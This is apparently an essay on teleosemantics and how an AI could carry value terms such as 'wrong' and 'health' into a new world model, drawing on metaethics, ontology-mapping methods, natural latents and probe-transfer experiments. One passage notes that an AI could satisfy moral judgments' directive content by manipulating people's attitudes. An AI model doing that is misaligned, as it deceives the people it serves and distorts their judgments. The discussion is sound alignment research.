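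A mechanism's rule is a set of pairs ⟨condition, process⟩. For each pair, selection favored the mechanism for carrying out that process in that condition. The rule fails when a condition holds and its paired process does not occur. A corrective signal is true when the rule it enforces has failed. For example, if the rule pairs receiving help with returning it, indignation at someone is true when that person has received help and not returned it. On this view, people use the word "wrong" to express these signals.

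Harms takes hunger, a simpler signal, to be true when the stomach is empty. A doctor could check that without knowing about any rule, but checking whether an act is wrong would require knowing which rules the system of cooperation evolved to follow.

One word may also depend on several such systems. Harms suggests that driving on the wrong side of the road could be wrong in three senses: it is stupid, it endangers others, and it breaks a convention. Each sense would depend on a different corrective mechanism with its own history. All three apply in this case, but Harms notes that they will not always coincide. An AI that looked for the referent of "wrong" might therefore find more than one.

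In *Adaptation and moral realism*, Harms (2000) concludes that moral signals have objective truth conditions, but only relative to a species, because those conditions depend on the history of that species' signals. A whole culture could be mistaken about what is wrong, since it cannot change that history. Another intelligent species could have different moral truths without either species being mistaken. Harms thinks this is objective enough to justify people's practical confidence in morality.

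### Sinclair's account of "wrong"

Sinclair, largely following the philosopher Allan Gibbard, gives moral judgments a more definite function, which is to coordinate what the members of a group do and feel, to their mutual benefit. For example, animals that groom one another all end up with fewer parasites, but they have to settle how long to spend on it. Ten minutes a day leaves the group more mobile, which suits members who resist parasites well but cannot fight off predators. Two hours a day suits members who fight well but suffer badly from parasites. This is a bargaining problem because either arrangement is better for everyone than no grooming, but different members do best under different arrangements.

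Natural selection can solve a recurring bargaining problem over many generations, but people keep running into new ones. They could fight over each one or punish anyone who resists, but moral discussion does less harm. People tell one another what they are prepared to do, tolerate and punish, and they can often reach an arrangement without carrying out any threats. For this to work, people's moral judgments have to influence their own behavior, and they have to be willing to express those judgments to others.

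Sinclair derives descriptive content from this function using both Millikan's consumer-based principle and an informational one, on which a state describes what its function is to indicate. A state's directive content is what its function is to bring about.

His model for moral judgment is Millikan's example of a hen that calls her chicks to food. The call's function is to bring the chicks over so that they eat, so it has the directive content "come here and eat". It performs this function in the normal way only if there is food where the hen is, so it also has the descriptive content "there is food here". The call always carries both contents together, and it sends the chicks straight to the food without their first forming a belief about food, consulting their desire to eat and working out what to do.

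The judgment that a type of action is wrong has the function of steering the group away from it. The judgment's directive content is that nobody does it, that everyone disapproves of it, and that everyone disapproves of those who fail to disapprove.

To find the descriptive content, Sinclair imagines a group that needs to agree quickly about sex and decides to condemn whatever Anna condemns. Anna condemns all of it. The group is now perfectly coordinated, but its members are frustrated and its population collapses. Their judgments have failed, because the function was coordination that benefits everyone. Steering people away from Φ did that in the past only when Φ belonged to a pattern that left them worse off. Sinclair therefore proposes:

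"Φ is wrong" describes Φ as belonging to a mutually disadvantageous pattern of action.

"Φ is right" has the same content as "Φ is wrong", but with "beneficial" in place of "disadvantageous". Sinclair derives this result from both the informational and the consumer-based principle. The account also covers actions that nobody had judged before. The first judgment that cloning is wrong had no history of its own, but it derived its function from the history of the mechanism that produced it.

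Sinclair does not think this is all "wrong" means. Someone could understand both terms, agree that murder is part of a mutually disadvantageous pattern and still deny that it is wrong. This is a version of the open question test that G. E. Moore used against definitions of "good". Bergman finds the test inconclusive, because teleosemantic content does not distinguish between two ways of describing the same condition. For rebinding, Bergman's reply may be enough, since an AI mainly needs to know which actions the word applies to.

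### What would follow for ethics

If moral judgments have naturalistic truth conditions, some of them are probably true. That would support moral realism, the view that some moral facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution counts against realism. People who believed they had special duties to their children took better care of them, so the belief spread. Whether parents really have such duties seems to play no part in this explanation. If so, people's moral beliefs would match independent moral facts only by coincidence.

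Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, replies that a belief can spread both because of what it makes people do and because it is often true. Cockroaches have hairs that sense moving air. When a predator disturbs the air, a neuron fires and the cockroach runs the other way. To explain how this mechanism evolved, a biologist has to mention both that the neuron fired often enough when a predator was there and that its firing made the cockroach run. Artiga argues that moral beliefs could have evolved in the same way. If they could, the fact that moral beliefs lead to useful behavior does not imply that they are untrue, though Artiga says the argument does not establish that there are moral facts.

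Biologists can identify predators independently of how cockroaches respond to them, but the realist's only candidate for what "wrong" tracks is mutual disadvantage, which philosophers derived from the theory. Even if people's judgments did track it, the realist would still have to argue that wrongness is mutual disadvantage. Sinclair agrees that a moral judgment can both cause behavior and represent a state of affairs, but he does not think this supports the view that moral beliefs evolved to track moral facts.

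Richard Joyce, who published a criticism of Harms in 2001, defends the view that moral judgments are systematically false. Sinclair credits Joyce, among others, with an idea that would explain how they could be false even if teleosemantics is true. People can combine simple concepts into a complex one that applies to nothing. "Unicorn" combines "horned" with "four-legged" and so on, each of which may have an ordinary history of selection. If "wrong" combines "harmful" with an authority that nobody can escape by not caring, and nothing has that authority, then nothing is wrong. A history of selection could still explain why people find the concept useful. An AI that applied Sinclair's formula would then track only one ingredient of the concept.

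In 2019, Jacob Ross went further than the realists by using teleosemantics to argue for conclusions about which actions are right. He reasons that if "right" refers to whatever meets a certain condition, and property d meets that condition, then an action is right if and only if it has d. According to Bergman, Ross's version makes the content of moral judgments relative.

Hambly and Yeo, in *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, argue that nobody can justify a moral conclusion by arguing from a theory of reference. Their main example is Richard Boyd's theory. They say people are not disposed to accept that a property makes actions right until they have checked whether it matters morally, for instance by considering cases, and an argument from reference skips that check. The argument may also be circular, because one way to support a theory of reference for "right" is to show that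 it gives plausible verdicts about what is right. Hambly and Yeo compare this to someone who sees zebra-like animals at a zoo, concludes that they are zebras, and infers that they are not painted mules. What the person sees supports the belief that they are zebras only if there is already reason to rule out painted mules.

If this is correct, an AI should not overturn people's considered moral judgments just because a theory of their evolutionary history conflicts with them. The history could still help it choose between candidate referents that already fit those judgments. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, adds that even knowing as a matter of fact what one ought to do leaves open what to do.

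### Bergman's case against descriptive content

Bergman accepts most of Sinclair's story about evolution but argues that it leads to the opposite conclusion, that moral judgments do not describe anything.

1. The function of the moral faculty is to produce and maintain mutually beneficial patterns of action, at least some of which solve bargaining problems. A moral judgment contributes by motivating the judge and other people to act in accordance with it (the bargaining thesis).
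2. Once a representation's function is settled, its content consists of all the specific and proximate normal conditions for performing that function (the exhaustion principle).
3. Judgments that favor rival solutions cannot all succeed in the same group at the same time, so they should not all count as true.
4. The content of "right" would therefore have to pick out a single best pattern for each group at each time.
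5. No property of patterns regularly explains which of them wins.
6. Moral judgments therefore have no descriptive content.

Bergman illustrates the third step with two people, Peter and Paul, on a cold night. One has to tend the fire while the other hunts, and both would rather stay by the fire. Peter judges that it is right for him to stay and for Paul to hunt. Paul judges the reverse. Either arrangement would keep them both alive, so on Sinclair's account both judgments are true. But they can act on only one, and they will starve if neither gives way.

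The account of "wrong" has a similar problem. Peter's staying by the fire is part of both a beneficial pattern, in which Paul hunts, and a disastrous one, in which Paul stays too. Sinclair's formulas therefore imply that Peter's staying is both right and wrong. Bergman thinks that, at least for a single person's judgments, an adequate account should respect the ordinary assumptions that two incompatible actions cannot both be morally required and that one action cannot be both right and wrong.

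To satisfy them, "right" would have to mean something like "part of the optimal pattern for my group at this time". This only helps if we can say what makes a pattern optimal, and if that explains why past judgments succeeded. Bergman lists four things that make a pattern more likely to win: it brings large or well-distributed benefits, it is easy to follow, it has influential supporters, and it continues what the group did before. These can favor different patterns, and which one wins may then depend on who bargains better, knows more or schemes more effectively.

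If someone combined the four into a single score, a pattern with a slightly lower score would sometimes defeat the one with the highest. By the definition of a normal condition, that victory would have to be a fluke, like a bee's finding flowers after following a false dance. But it would have come about through the same kind of negotiation as any other victory. Bergman concludes that no score could be the normal condition for moral judgments to succeed.

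Moral judgments would then resemble desires. Someone who wants a sugary snack may find one in the kitchen, buy one or steal one. The desire can succeed in so many different circumstances that none of them is the normal condition for its success, so it has directive content but does not describe the world. Sinclair (2017) reaches a similar view in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, but from a different theory of content, on which a concept's role in a person's thinking determines what the concept is. He argues that ties to motivating states distinguish moral concepts from others, and that moral concepts do not refer to robust properties in the world.

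### Does the argument work?

Bergman calls it an argument from ignorance and invites others to propose a regular mechanism behind bargaining outcomes, since the argument relies on being unable to imagine one. The argument also has a problem with how its steps fit together.

Bergman infers from the clash between Peter and Paul that Sinclair has left out a normal condition. But normal conditions do not guarantee success, as Bergman acknowledges, and Bergman also rejects a rival principle on which true representations must ensure it. Peter's judgment could therefore meet every normal condition and still lose. Bergman would answer that losing to a rival is not an accident, so some condition must be missing. Yet according to the fifth step, no regular condition determines who wins. If there is no such condition, the exhaustion principle adds nothing more, and may require only being part of a mutually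 beneficial pattern.

That would leave the two assumptions about "right" and "wrong" as the main evidence against Sinclair. Sinclair could say that the judgments clash because they motivate incompatible actions, much as a person can have two desires that can't both be satisfied. Bergman prefers to explain the clash by the judgments' descriptive content alone, which is simpler and also works for theories on which moral judgments only describe. This is a reason to look for a better account of their content, but it doesn't show that they have none.

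The comparison with desire is also imperfect. A desire for a snack has no specific condition for success, but Bergman agrees that a judgment of rightness has one, because it can perform its function in the normal way only if the action it favors is part of a mutually beneficial pattern.

Sinclair's formula holds up better against this argument than it does as a guide for an AI. Nearly any action fits one pattern of behavior that would benefit everyone and another that would harm everyone, depending on what other people do. So an AI that used the formula to decide what is wrong would have to both condemn and approve almost every action.

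The formula could be narrowed so that "wrong" means "breaks a mutually beneficial pattern that the group already follows". This fits the many everyday moral judgments that maintain an existing arrangement. It also removes the rivalry, because if Paul has always hunted and Peter has always kept the fire, only one pattern is in force. But it fits reformers badly. Slaveholders in a slaveholding society had not broken an existing arrangement, so under this definition it would be false to say that they were doing wrong. Reformers and people who enforce existing rules use the same word, and it is hard to find a condition that explains the success of both uses and is narrow enough to be useful.

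### Whether directive content could give an AI a target

Even if Bergman is right that moral judgments only direct people, an AI might still be able to aim at what they direct people toward. This looks most promising for ordinary desires, which David Papineau gives an account of in his book chapter "Teleosemantics" (2016).

Papineau distinguishes a part's specific function from the further effects it contributes to. A heart's specific function is to pump blood. It also helps to circulate oxygen, but if the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates, the heart still performs its specific function. Desires have specific functions too. The desire for water has the function of getting water into the body, and it performs that function even if the person's stomach is diseased and the water does them no good. Other desires are for sex or social esteem. All of these desires exist because they helped people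 survive and reproduce, but on Papineau's account survival and reproduction are not their specific functions.

Desires also help determine what beliefs are about. When a representation leads someone to act in pursuit of a desire's specific end, it represents the condition that ensures the action brings about that end. If a belief leads a thirsty monkey to walk to a stream, the belief is true if there is water in the stream, since that is what makes the walk end in drinking.

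So a desire can give an AI a target without describing anything. If someone wants water, the AI can bring them water, even after it has replaced its theory of chemistry. It still needs descriptive concepts to do this, because it has to work out what "water" refers to in its new model. The argument also depends on Papineau's view that the desire is for its specific end, here water, rather than for survival, and other philosophers dispute that view.

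Moral judgments are harder to use. The directive content of "murder is wrong" includes a world without murder, but that content belongs to the whole judgment, not to the word "wrong". If "wrong" has no descriptive content, it has no extension, so an AI could not ask whether a new action, such as copying a person's mind without consent, is wrong. It could only find out who condemns the action and what they want done about it.

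People would also give the AI conflicting instructions, since Peter's judgment and Paul's direct the group toward different arrangements. The AI would have no way to treat a moral judgment as mistaken. If someone condemns vaccination because of a false rumor, the directive content is that nobody vaccinates. The AI could correct the rumor, but it could not say that the condemnation was false. Because the directive content also includes everyone's disapproval, an AI could satisfy part of it by manipulating people's attitudes.

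An AI could instead aim at the function of moral judgments, which on Sinclair's account is mutually beneficial cooperation. It could then recognize that acting on the rumor about vaccines would leave everyone worse off. Peter and Paul would still have to settle who hunts, because both arrangements serve that function equally well. The AI could rule out the arrangement in which they both starve and let them choose between the other two. It would then have a partial target, but it would have given up on finding out what "wrong" refers to.

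### Health, pain and person

Many of the value terms that an AI would need are not moral verdicts, and the same procedure gives clearer results for some of them, such as "health". People judge whether someone is healthy partly to decide whether that person should work, rest or have treatment. When the judgment made those decisions go well, it did so because the person's body was in the state that the judgment indicated. For example, a sick person rested and recovered, or a healthy one went hunting and came back with food. The judgment also has directive content, like the hen's call, but it is fairly easy to say what it describes.

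Bergman's argument does not apply to this case. If two healers disagree about what is wrong with a patient, the treatment's success depends on the patient's body, and winning the argument does not make a healer right. There is a fact about what made past judgments useful, though discovering it may take medical research. Even so, "health" may cover several different bodily conditions.

The concept of pain is distinct from the feeling. The feeling plausibly functions to make an animal protect an injured part of its body, which would make injury the feeling's normal condition. On that view, pain that seems to come from an amputated limb misrepresents the body. But people use the concept of pain to decide whom to comfort and treat, and for that purpose the concept has to correspond to the feeling, whether or not there is an injury. An AI that assigned the content of the feeling to the concept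 might heal injuries but ignore the amputee, on the grounds that the missing limb is not injured.

"Person" falls somewhere between "health" and "wrong". People use it to recognize who can keep a promise, follow an argument or take responsibility, and success in this use depends on what the individual can do. They also use it to decide whom the group must protect. Disputes about whether a fetus, an ape or an AI is a person are partly negotiations of the kind Bergman describes. A teleosemantic account might therefore give the word a clear referent in the first use but leave its referent unsettled in the second.

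### Would different histories give "good" different meanings?

Some naturalists explain the reference of moral terms without appealing to functions. Boyd (1988) argues in *How to Be a Moral Realist* that a term refers to a kind of thing if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say using the term approximately true of that kind. He suggests that "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, including love, friendship, health, control over one's own life and the enjoyment of art. As people have learned more about human needs, they have changed what they call good accordingly.

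Boyd's account covers recent concepts more easily than teleosemantics does, because it needs no history of selection. But it requires people's use of a word to become more accurate over time, whereas Millikan allows most uses of a representation to be false as long as the true ones explain its survival. If people's moral views have been getting worse for a long time, Boyd's account could imply that "good" was never about the cluster. On Millikan's account, the cluster could still be the referent if it explains why the word was useful.

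The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a well-known objection to Boyd in the early 1990s. They imagined a planet, Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use "good" and "right" much as people on Earth do, to decide how to act and to criticize one another. But the inhabitants feel guilt more readily than people do and sympathy less readily, so a different property regulates their use of the words. For example, that property might concern duties, while the one that regulates the words on Earth concerns the consequences of actions.

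On Boyd's account, "right" then refers to different properties on the two planets. If a visitor from Earth says it is right to lie to save a life and a local denies it, they are not contradicting each other, any more than two people who use "bank" for different things. Horgan and Timmons find this hard to believe, because the visitor and the local seem to have a real moral disagreement. Their 1996 paper, *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, argues that realists who treat "good" like a scientific term for a natural kind end up as relativists.

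Defenders of naturalism commonly reply by explaining away the intuition that the speakers disagree, or by giving a different account of how moral language works. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes both replies and offers a third based on Boyd's own theory. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, doubts that anyone has reliable intuitions about such remote communities and welcomes the conclusion that the speakers do not disagree. Street's argument assumes that evolution could have given people any of countless sets of moral beliefs, most of them false. But if creatures with a different history would have had different moral concepts, their beliefs need not conflict with ours, and we did not need luck to be right.

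The implications of teleosemantics for Moral Twin Earth depend on what selection favored there. If moral judgments spread on both planets because they produced mutual benefit, Sinclair's formula gives "right" the same general meaning on each, though the inhabitants may apply it to different actions because different actions benefit them. But if the benefit has to be mutual only within the speaker's own group, as in Bergman's formula for an optimal pattern, a visitor who calls an action "right" and a local who denies that it is can both be speaking truly, just as one person can truly say "I am hungry" while another truly says "I am not". If moral judgments on the other planet spread because they kept subordinates obedient, the two planets' words would differ more deeply in meaning, even if people used them in the same tone and on the same occasions.

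Directive content can account for some of the remaining disagreement. The visitor's judgment directs people to lie when it would save a life and the local's directs them not to, so the judgments conflict even if their descriptive contents do not. Dogramaci likewise distinguishes disagreement in content from disagreement over what to do. Teleosemanticists who accept both descriptive and directive content can therefore explain why the two speakers seem to disagree, but this explanation does not make either speaker mistaken.

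Human communities share most of their genetic history, so any differences in what their value terms refer to would come mainly from culture. If social learning can give a concept its function, two communities may have kept their words for "good" in use for different reasons, and the words may refer to different things even if each correctly translates the other. An AI that learned the word from the writings of many communities would have to decide which communities' histories determine what it refers to, or look for a function that all the histories share.

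## Carrying a value term into a new world model, step by step

Suppose an AI learned the word "health" in one world model and now uses another. Millikan's theory implies a procedure for finding out what the word refers to in the new model, but it takes some reconstruction because she was explaining how bees and people represent things, not how to design an AI. Philosophers have long discussed a simpler case, in which a word kept its referent through a change of theory.

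### Water before and after chemistry

People talked about water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is H₂O. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that they had been referring to H₂O all along. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst but has a different chemical makeup, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, but Putnam held that "water" already referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids that speakers on each planet had been dealing with. Kripke similarly held that scientists discover the nature of a substance that people could already refer to.

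On this view, when chemists stopped believing that water was an element, they still used "water" to refer to the same substance. An AI that revises its theory of health or suffering should ideally keep using those terms to refer to the same things.

Samples alone do not settle which kind of thing a word refers to, since a glass of water is also a sample of liquids and of drinks. A teleosemanticist can narrow this down by asking which property explains why the concept of water was useful. People used the concept to find something to drink, and drinking helped them because of what the liquid was made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions water as a difficulty for theories that tie content to causes, because people respond to how water looks and tastes rather than to its hidden structure. Consumer-based theories avoid this difficulty, because a property can benefit people who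 cannot detect it.

The two approaches may still disagree about Twin Earth. If XYZ hydrates people as well as H₂O does, then "it was a liquid that hydrates people" explains past successes on Earth in less detail than "it was H₂O". Someone who shares Shea's preference for the least detailed explanation might conclude that "water" refers to both liquids, which Putnam denies. For value terms, the broader reading may be better, because few people would want an AI to decide that someone with an unusual body chemistry could not be healthy.

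### The procedure

For a value term and a new world model, Millikan's account of the bee dance becomes five steps:

1. Identify the concept's consumers, meaning the people and practices that act on judgments containing it, and what acting on those judgments achieves for them.
2. Collect past occasions on which they acted on such a judgment, and note which ones succeeded in the way that kept the concept in use.
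3. Describe those occasions in the terms of the new model.
4. Find the variable in the new model, or the combination of variables, that explains the successes.
5. Bind the term to that variable.

The last three steps don't use the old theory. The AI needs to know what people did and what happened to them, but it doesn't have to translate what they believed.

The restrictions that keep oxygen and distant causes out of the content of a bee's dance apply to the search for a variable too. If two candidates usually occur together, the AI should also check whether one of them makes the other irrelevant. Let S stand for success, V for one candidate and W for its rival. V makes W irrelevant if

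P(S | V, W) = P(S | V),

so that someone who knows V cannot predict success any better by also learning W. Statistics of this kind are only evidence, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes selection for a property as a causal matter. The property must have helped to bring about the selection.

The new model must be able to represent the past occasions. Arbital's AIXI-atomic, which can only consider universes made of classical atoms, could not follow the procedure after discovering nuclear physics, because it cannot accurately describe what its programmers had been handling.

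Teleosemantics also risks circularity. If care succeeds when the patient becomes healthy, an AI that doesn't know what "health" refers to can't count the successes. A teleosemanticist therefore has to define success by whatever kept the concept in use. For example, patients who went back to work could feed their families, and other people copied the healers who had treated them. An AI can describe survival and imitation without first interpreting a value term. But what "health" refers to will depend on which of these effects is the concept's function, and philosophers disagree about how to decide that.

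### From humours to physiology

For many centuries, European physicians explained health as a balance of four bodily fluids, or humours: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. Later physicians replaced this theory with modern physiology. Suppose an AI learned the word "health" from humoral medicine and then adopts a physiological model, which has no variable for the balance of the humours. If "healthy" meant "having balanced humours", the AI would have to conclude that nobody had ever been healthy.

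The procedure avoids this conclusion. The concept's consumers are the people who decide whether someone should work, rest or have treatment. Imagine records of 100 past acts of care in which carers judged a patient healthy and let them go back to work. The care succeeded if the patient could manage the work. Using the physiological model, the AI reconstructs whether each patient's body was working well and whether the patient looked well, with good color and clear eyes. The counts are invented:

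| Patient's condition | Acts of care | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body worked well and looked well | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Body worked well but looked ill | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Body looked well but worked badly | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Carers called all 100 patients healthy. Of these, 90 had a body that worked well and 90 looked well, so an AI that only counted how often the word went with each property would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

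Given the success rates, the AI should bind "health" to the working body. Among patients whose bodies worked well, 90% managed the work whether or not they looked ill. Among patients who looked well, 90% managed it if their bodies worked well and 10% if they did not. Once the AI knows how well the body worked, it learns nothing more about success from the patient's appearance. This fits physiology, because a person lifts and carries with muscles, heart and lungs, and a good complexion does not help.

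On this reading, 90 of the carers' 100 judgments were true, even though their theory of health was false. Nine of the true judgments led to failure, perhaps because the patient had an accident at work, and one false judgment led to success, perhaps because there was little work that day. These results don't affect the binding, just as a bee that finds flowers by luck doesn't change what the dance is about.

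The AI can also use the binding to decide cases the carers never met. If a new drug improves people's color while damaging their livers, the AI should not count it as making them healthier.

This result depends entirely on the 20 patients whose appearance did not match their physical condition. If the AI had records of only the other 80, both properties would explain the successes equally well. A complete application would also include patients whom carers judged sick and told to rest, because the variable has to explain why those judgments were useful too.

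People used words for health to decide whom to nurse long before anyone proposed the humours. "Health" was therefore not just shorthand for the theory, and it is reasonable to treat the theory as a mistaken account of something people could already refer to. If a physician had instead introduced a technical term defined as "having balanced humours", that term would apply to nobody, just as "unicorn" applies to nothing.

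### A distinction that no past case tests

A better model often divides one old variable into two. Suppose the AI learns that "the body works well" covers two properties, performance (the organs are currently doing their jobs) and repair (the body can heal its own injuries). The 90 patients whose bodies worked well had both properties, and the other 10 had neither.

The success rate is then 81 in 90 both for patients with performance and for patients with repair. To find out whether one property makes the other irrelevant, the AI would need patients who had only one of them. There were none, and more records of the same kind would not help.

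The difference matters once the AI can produce one without the other. It might develop a daily infusion that keeps every organ performing in a body that can no longer repair itself. Patients on the infusion are healthy if "health" refers to performance, but not if it refers to repair, in which case an AI that promotes health should look for another treatment.

Asking which property caused the past successes may not settle what "health" refers to, because both could have contributed. Well-functioning organs got patients through the day, and repair kept small injuries from ending their working lives. If every specific and proximate normal condition belongs to the content, as Bergman proposes, "health" requires both. Someone who prefers a less detailed explanation might keep only one.

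The AI could also use its physiological model to predict what would have happened to patients with performance alone. But those patients never existed, so their successes can't have helped to keep the concept in use. A teleosemanticist who relied on such predictions would need to explain how events that never happened can fix what a word refers to. Without such an explanation, the AI can tell people that the two properties can occur separately and ask which they care about. Their answer would settle how to use the word from now on without showing what it already meant.

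### Matching the structure of two models

De Blanc's method translates a utility function without using history by looking for a map between the old and new models that lets each simulate the other as accurately as possible.

Both models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with some probability, and the agent receives an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

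The map φ: O₁ → O₀ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility of the old states it maps to:

U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) U(r).

A second map, φ⁻¹: O₀ → O₁, goes the other way, though it need not be an exact inverse. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. If the maps are good, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ will be close to T₁ˣ. The models should also predict similar observations after translation, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same should hold in the other direction. The method therefore chooses the two maps that minimize

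Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. For probability distributions p and q, the divergence is Σ p log(p/q). It is zero if p and q are the same and grows as q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under p.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. A program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. The best φ from ten runs was:

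| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old place 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old place 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old place 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| **Old place 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end maps to the corresponding end, and the new middle place is split almost evenly between the two old middle places. The old utility was 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, so the new utility is 1 at place 5 and 0 elsewhere, as one would hope. If the old places had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new middle place would be worth about 1.5.

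De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends of the corridor, but the new middle place comes back as itself only 28% of the time and otherwise mostly as one of its neighbors. This does no harm here because the agent cares only about the right end. An agent that wanted to stand in the middle could lose its target.

This method needs no records of past successes and no theory of what a concept is for. It also assigns a number to every new state. The teleosemantic procedure gives "health" a referent but doesn't determine how much a year of health is worth compared with other things people value.

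However, de Blanc's method needs two explicit models that share the same actions and observations, and it relies on the old model being roughly right, which humoral medicine was not. Many physicians believed that bleeding a patient with a fever restored the balance of the humours. To preserve that prediction, the method would have to match "balanced" with some physiological state that bleeding produces, such as being pale and weak. Other parts of the humoral model might lead the method to a better match, but the old model's errors would still influence what the AI took health to be. The teleosemantic procedure can ignore those errors because it depends only on when acting on judgments of health worked.

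De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. Later researchers have trained neural networks to do something similar on a much larger scale. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, which works with text encoders, networks that turn a text into a list of numbers. It translates one encoder's numbers into another's. The training data never pairs the two encoders' outputs for the same text, so vec2vec has to rely on how each encoder arranges texts in general. For one pair of encoders, the researchers translated a text's numbers and compared the result with 8,192 candidates from the other encoder. The closest match was the right text 99% of the time. So structure alone can be enough to match two representations closely, at least for encoders of ordinary text.

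### Concepts that other models must be able to express

Both methods assume that the new model contains something suitable to bind the term to. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which one agent can count on this without knowing the internal workings of the other agent's model.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two groups of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Two conditions matter for a latent Λ:

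- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either group of observations is enough to determine Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty about Λ that remains, in bits.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Anyone can estimate it from any sizeable part of the gas, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about one part from the details of a distant part.

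Suppose Alice's latent and Bob's both satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain hers is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. Redundancy is enough because Bob's latent must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. If Alice can work out her latent from either group alone, it is part of that shared information, so Bob's latent determines it. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

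The theorem also covers small errors. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, then the mediating latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the redundant one. In the paper's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and takes the median of each batch, which shows whether heads or tails was more common. Either batch almost determines the other's median, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty. The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, so by the theorem it determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Any other latent that satisfies mediation must also nearly determine the median, because the median is redundant. The median is not a natural latent, since it leaves out how biased the coin is.

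Health might fit this pattern. Let X₁ and X₂ be two thorough medical examinations of the same patient, a week apart. Suppose a doctor could tell from either one whether the patient was healthy. Then an AI whose latents explained everything the examinations had in common would have enough information to work out the patient's health, even without a variable labeled "health".

The guarantee has several limits. Many pairs of observations have no interesting natural latent, even an approximate one. If X₁ were how well someone runs and X₂ how quickly a cut heals, neither would be enough to tell whether the person was healthy. The agents also have to make the same predictions about the observations. A humoral physician and a modern one would disagree about how bleeding affects patients, so the theorem could apply only to observations on which their predictions match. Finally, the theorem guarantees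 that a function exists, but the function may be hard to find or compute.

Most importantly for value terms, the guarantee covers too many things to settle which one a term refers to. Both examinations would also reveal the patient's eye color and whether the patient looked well. If performance and repair each show up in both examinations, the AI can express both. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents must still find out which words refer to which latents. Their theorem helps with location, which is whether the AI's model contains enough information to pick something out. The teleosemantic procedure addresses reference and could help choose among the things the theorem guarantees the AI can express.

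### Finding the same concept in different networks

Experiments on neural networks test location more directly. Researchers often look for a direction that represents a concept in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a simple classifier that uses such a direction to detect the concept. Steering pushes the activations along a direction to change the network's behavior. If two networks represent a concept similarly, a simple map between their activations should carry the probe or the steering direction from one to the other.

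Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained maps of this kind between smaller and larger models of the same family. To test the maps, they ran text through the first half of the smaller model, mapped the activations across and ran them through the remaining layers of the larger model. For two versions of GPT-2, an early language model, the combination predicted text about as well as the smaller model alone. For two Gemma models, it did worse than either model. Features that respond to sentence structure carried over fairly consistently, while features that respond to meaning tended to carry over either well or badly. A good average result is therefore weak evidence that any particular value concept carried over well.

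Models from different families also share some concepts. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted linear maps between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model on 12,800 neutral texts. They then used the maps to transfer directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment, which had played no part in the fitting. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. Transferred steering directions kept 44–93% of their effect. They did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive under the rule the researchers had set in advance.

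Even within one model, the direction that best detected truthfulness was less effective for steering than the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. At the same level of side effects, it changed the model's answers only 21–64% as much. So engineers who find a variable that reliably detects health may still not have found the one that guides the AI's decisions about health.

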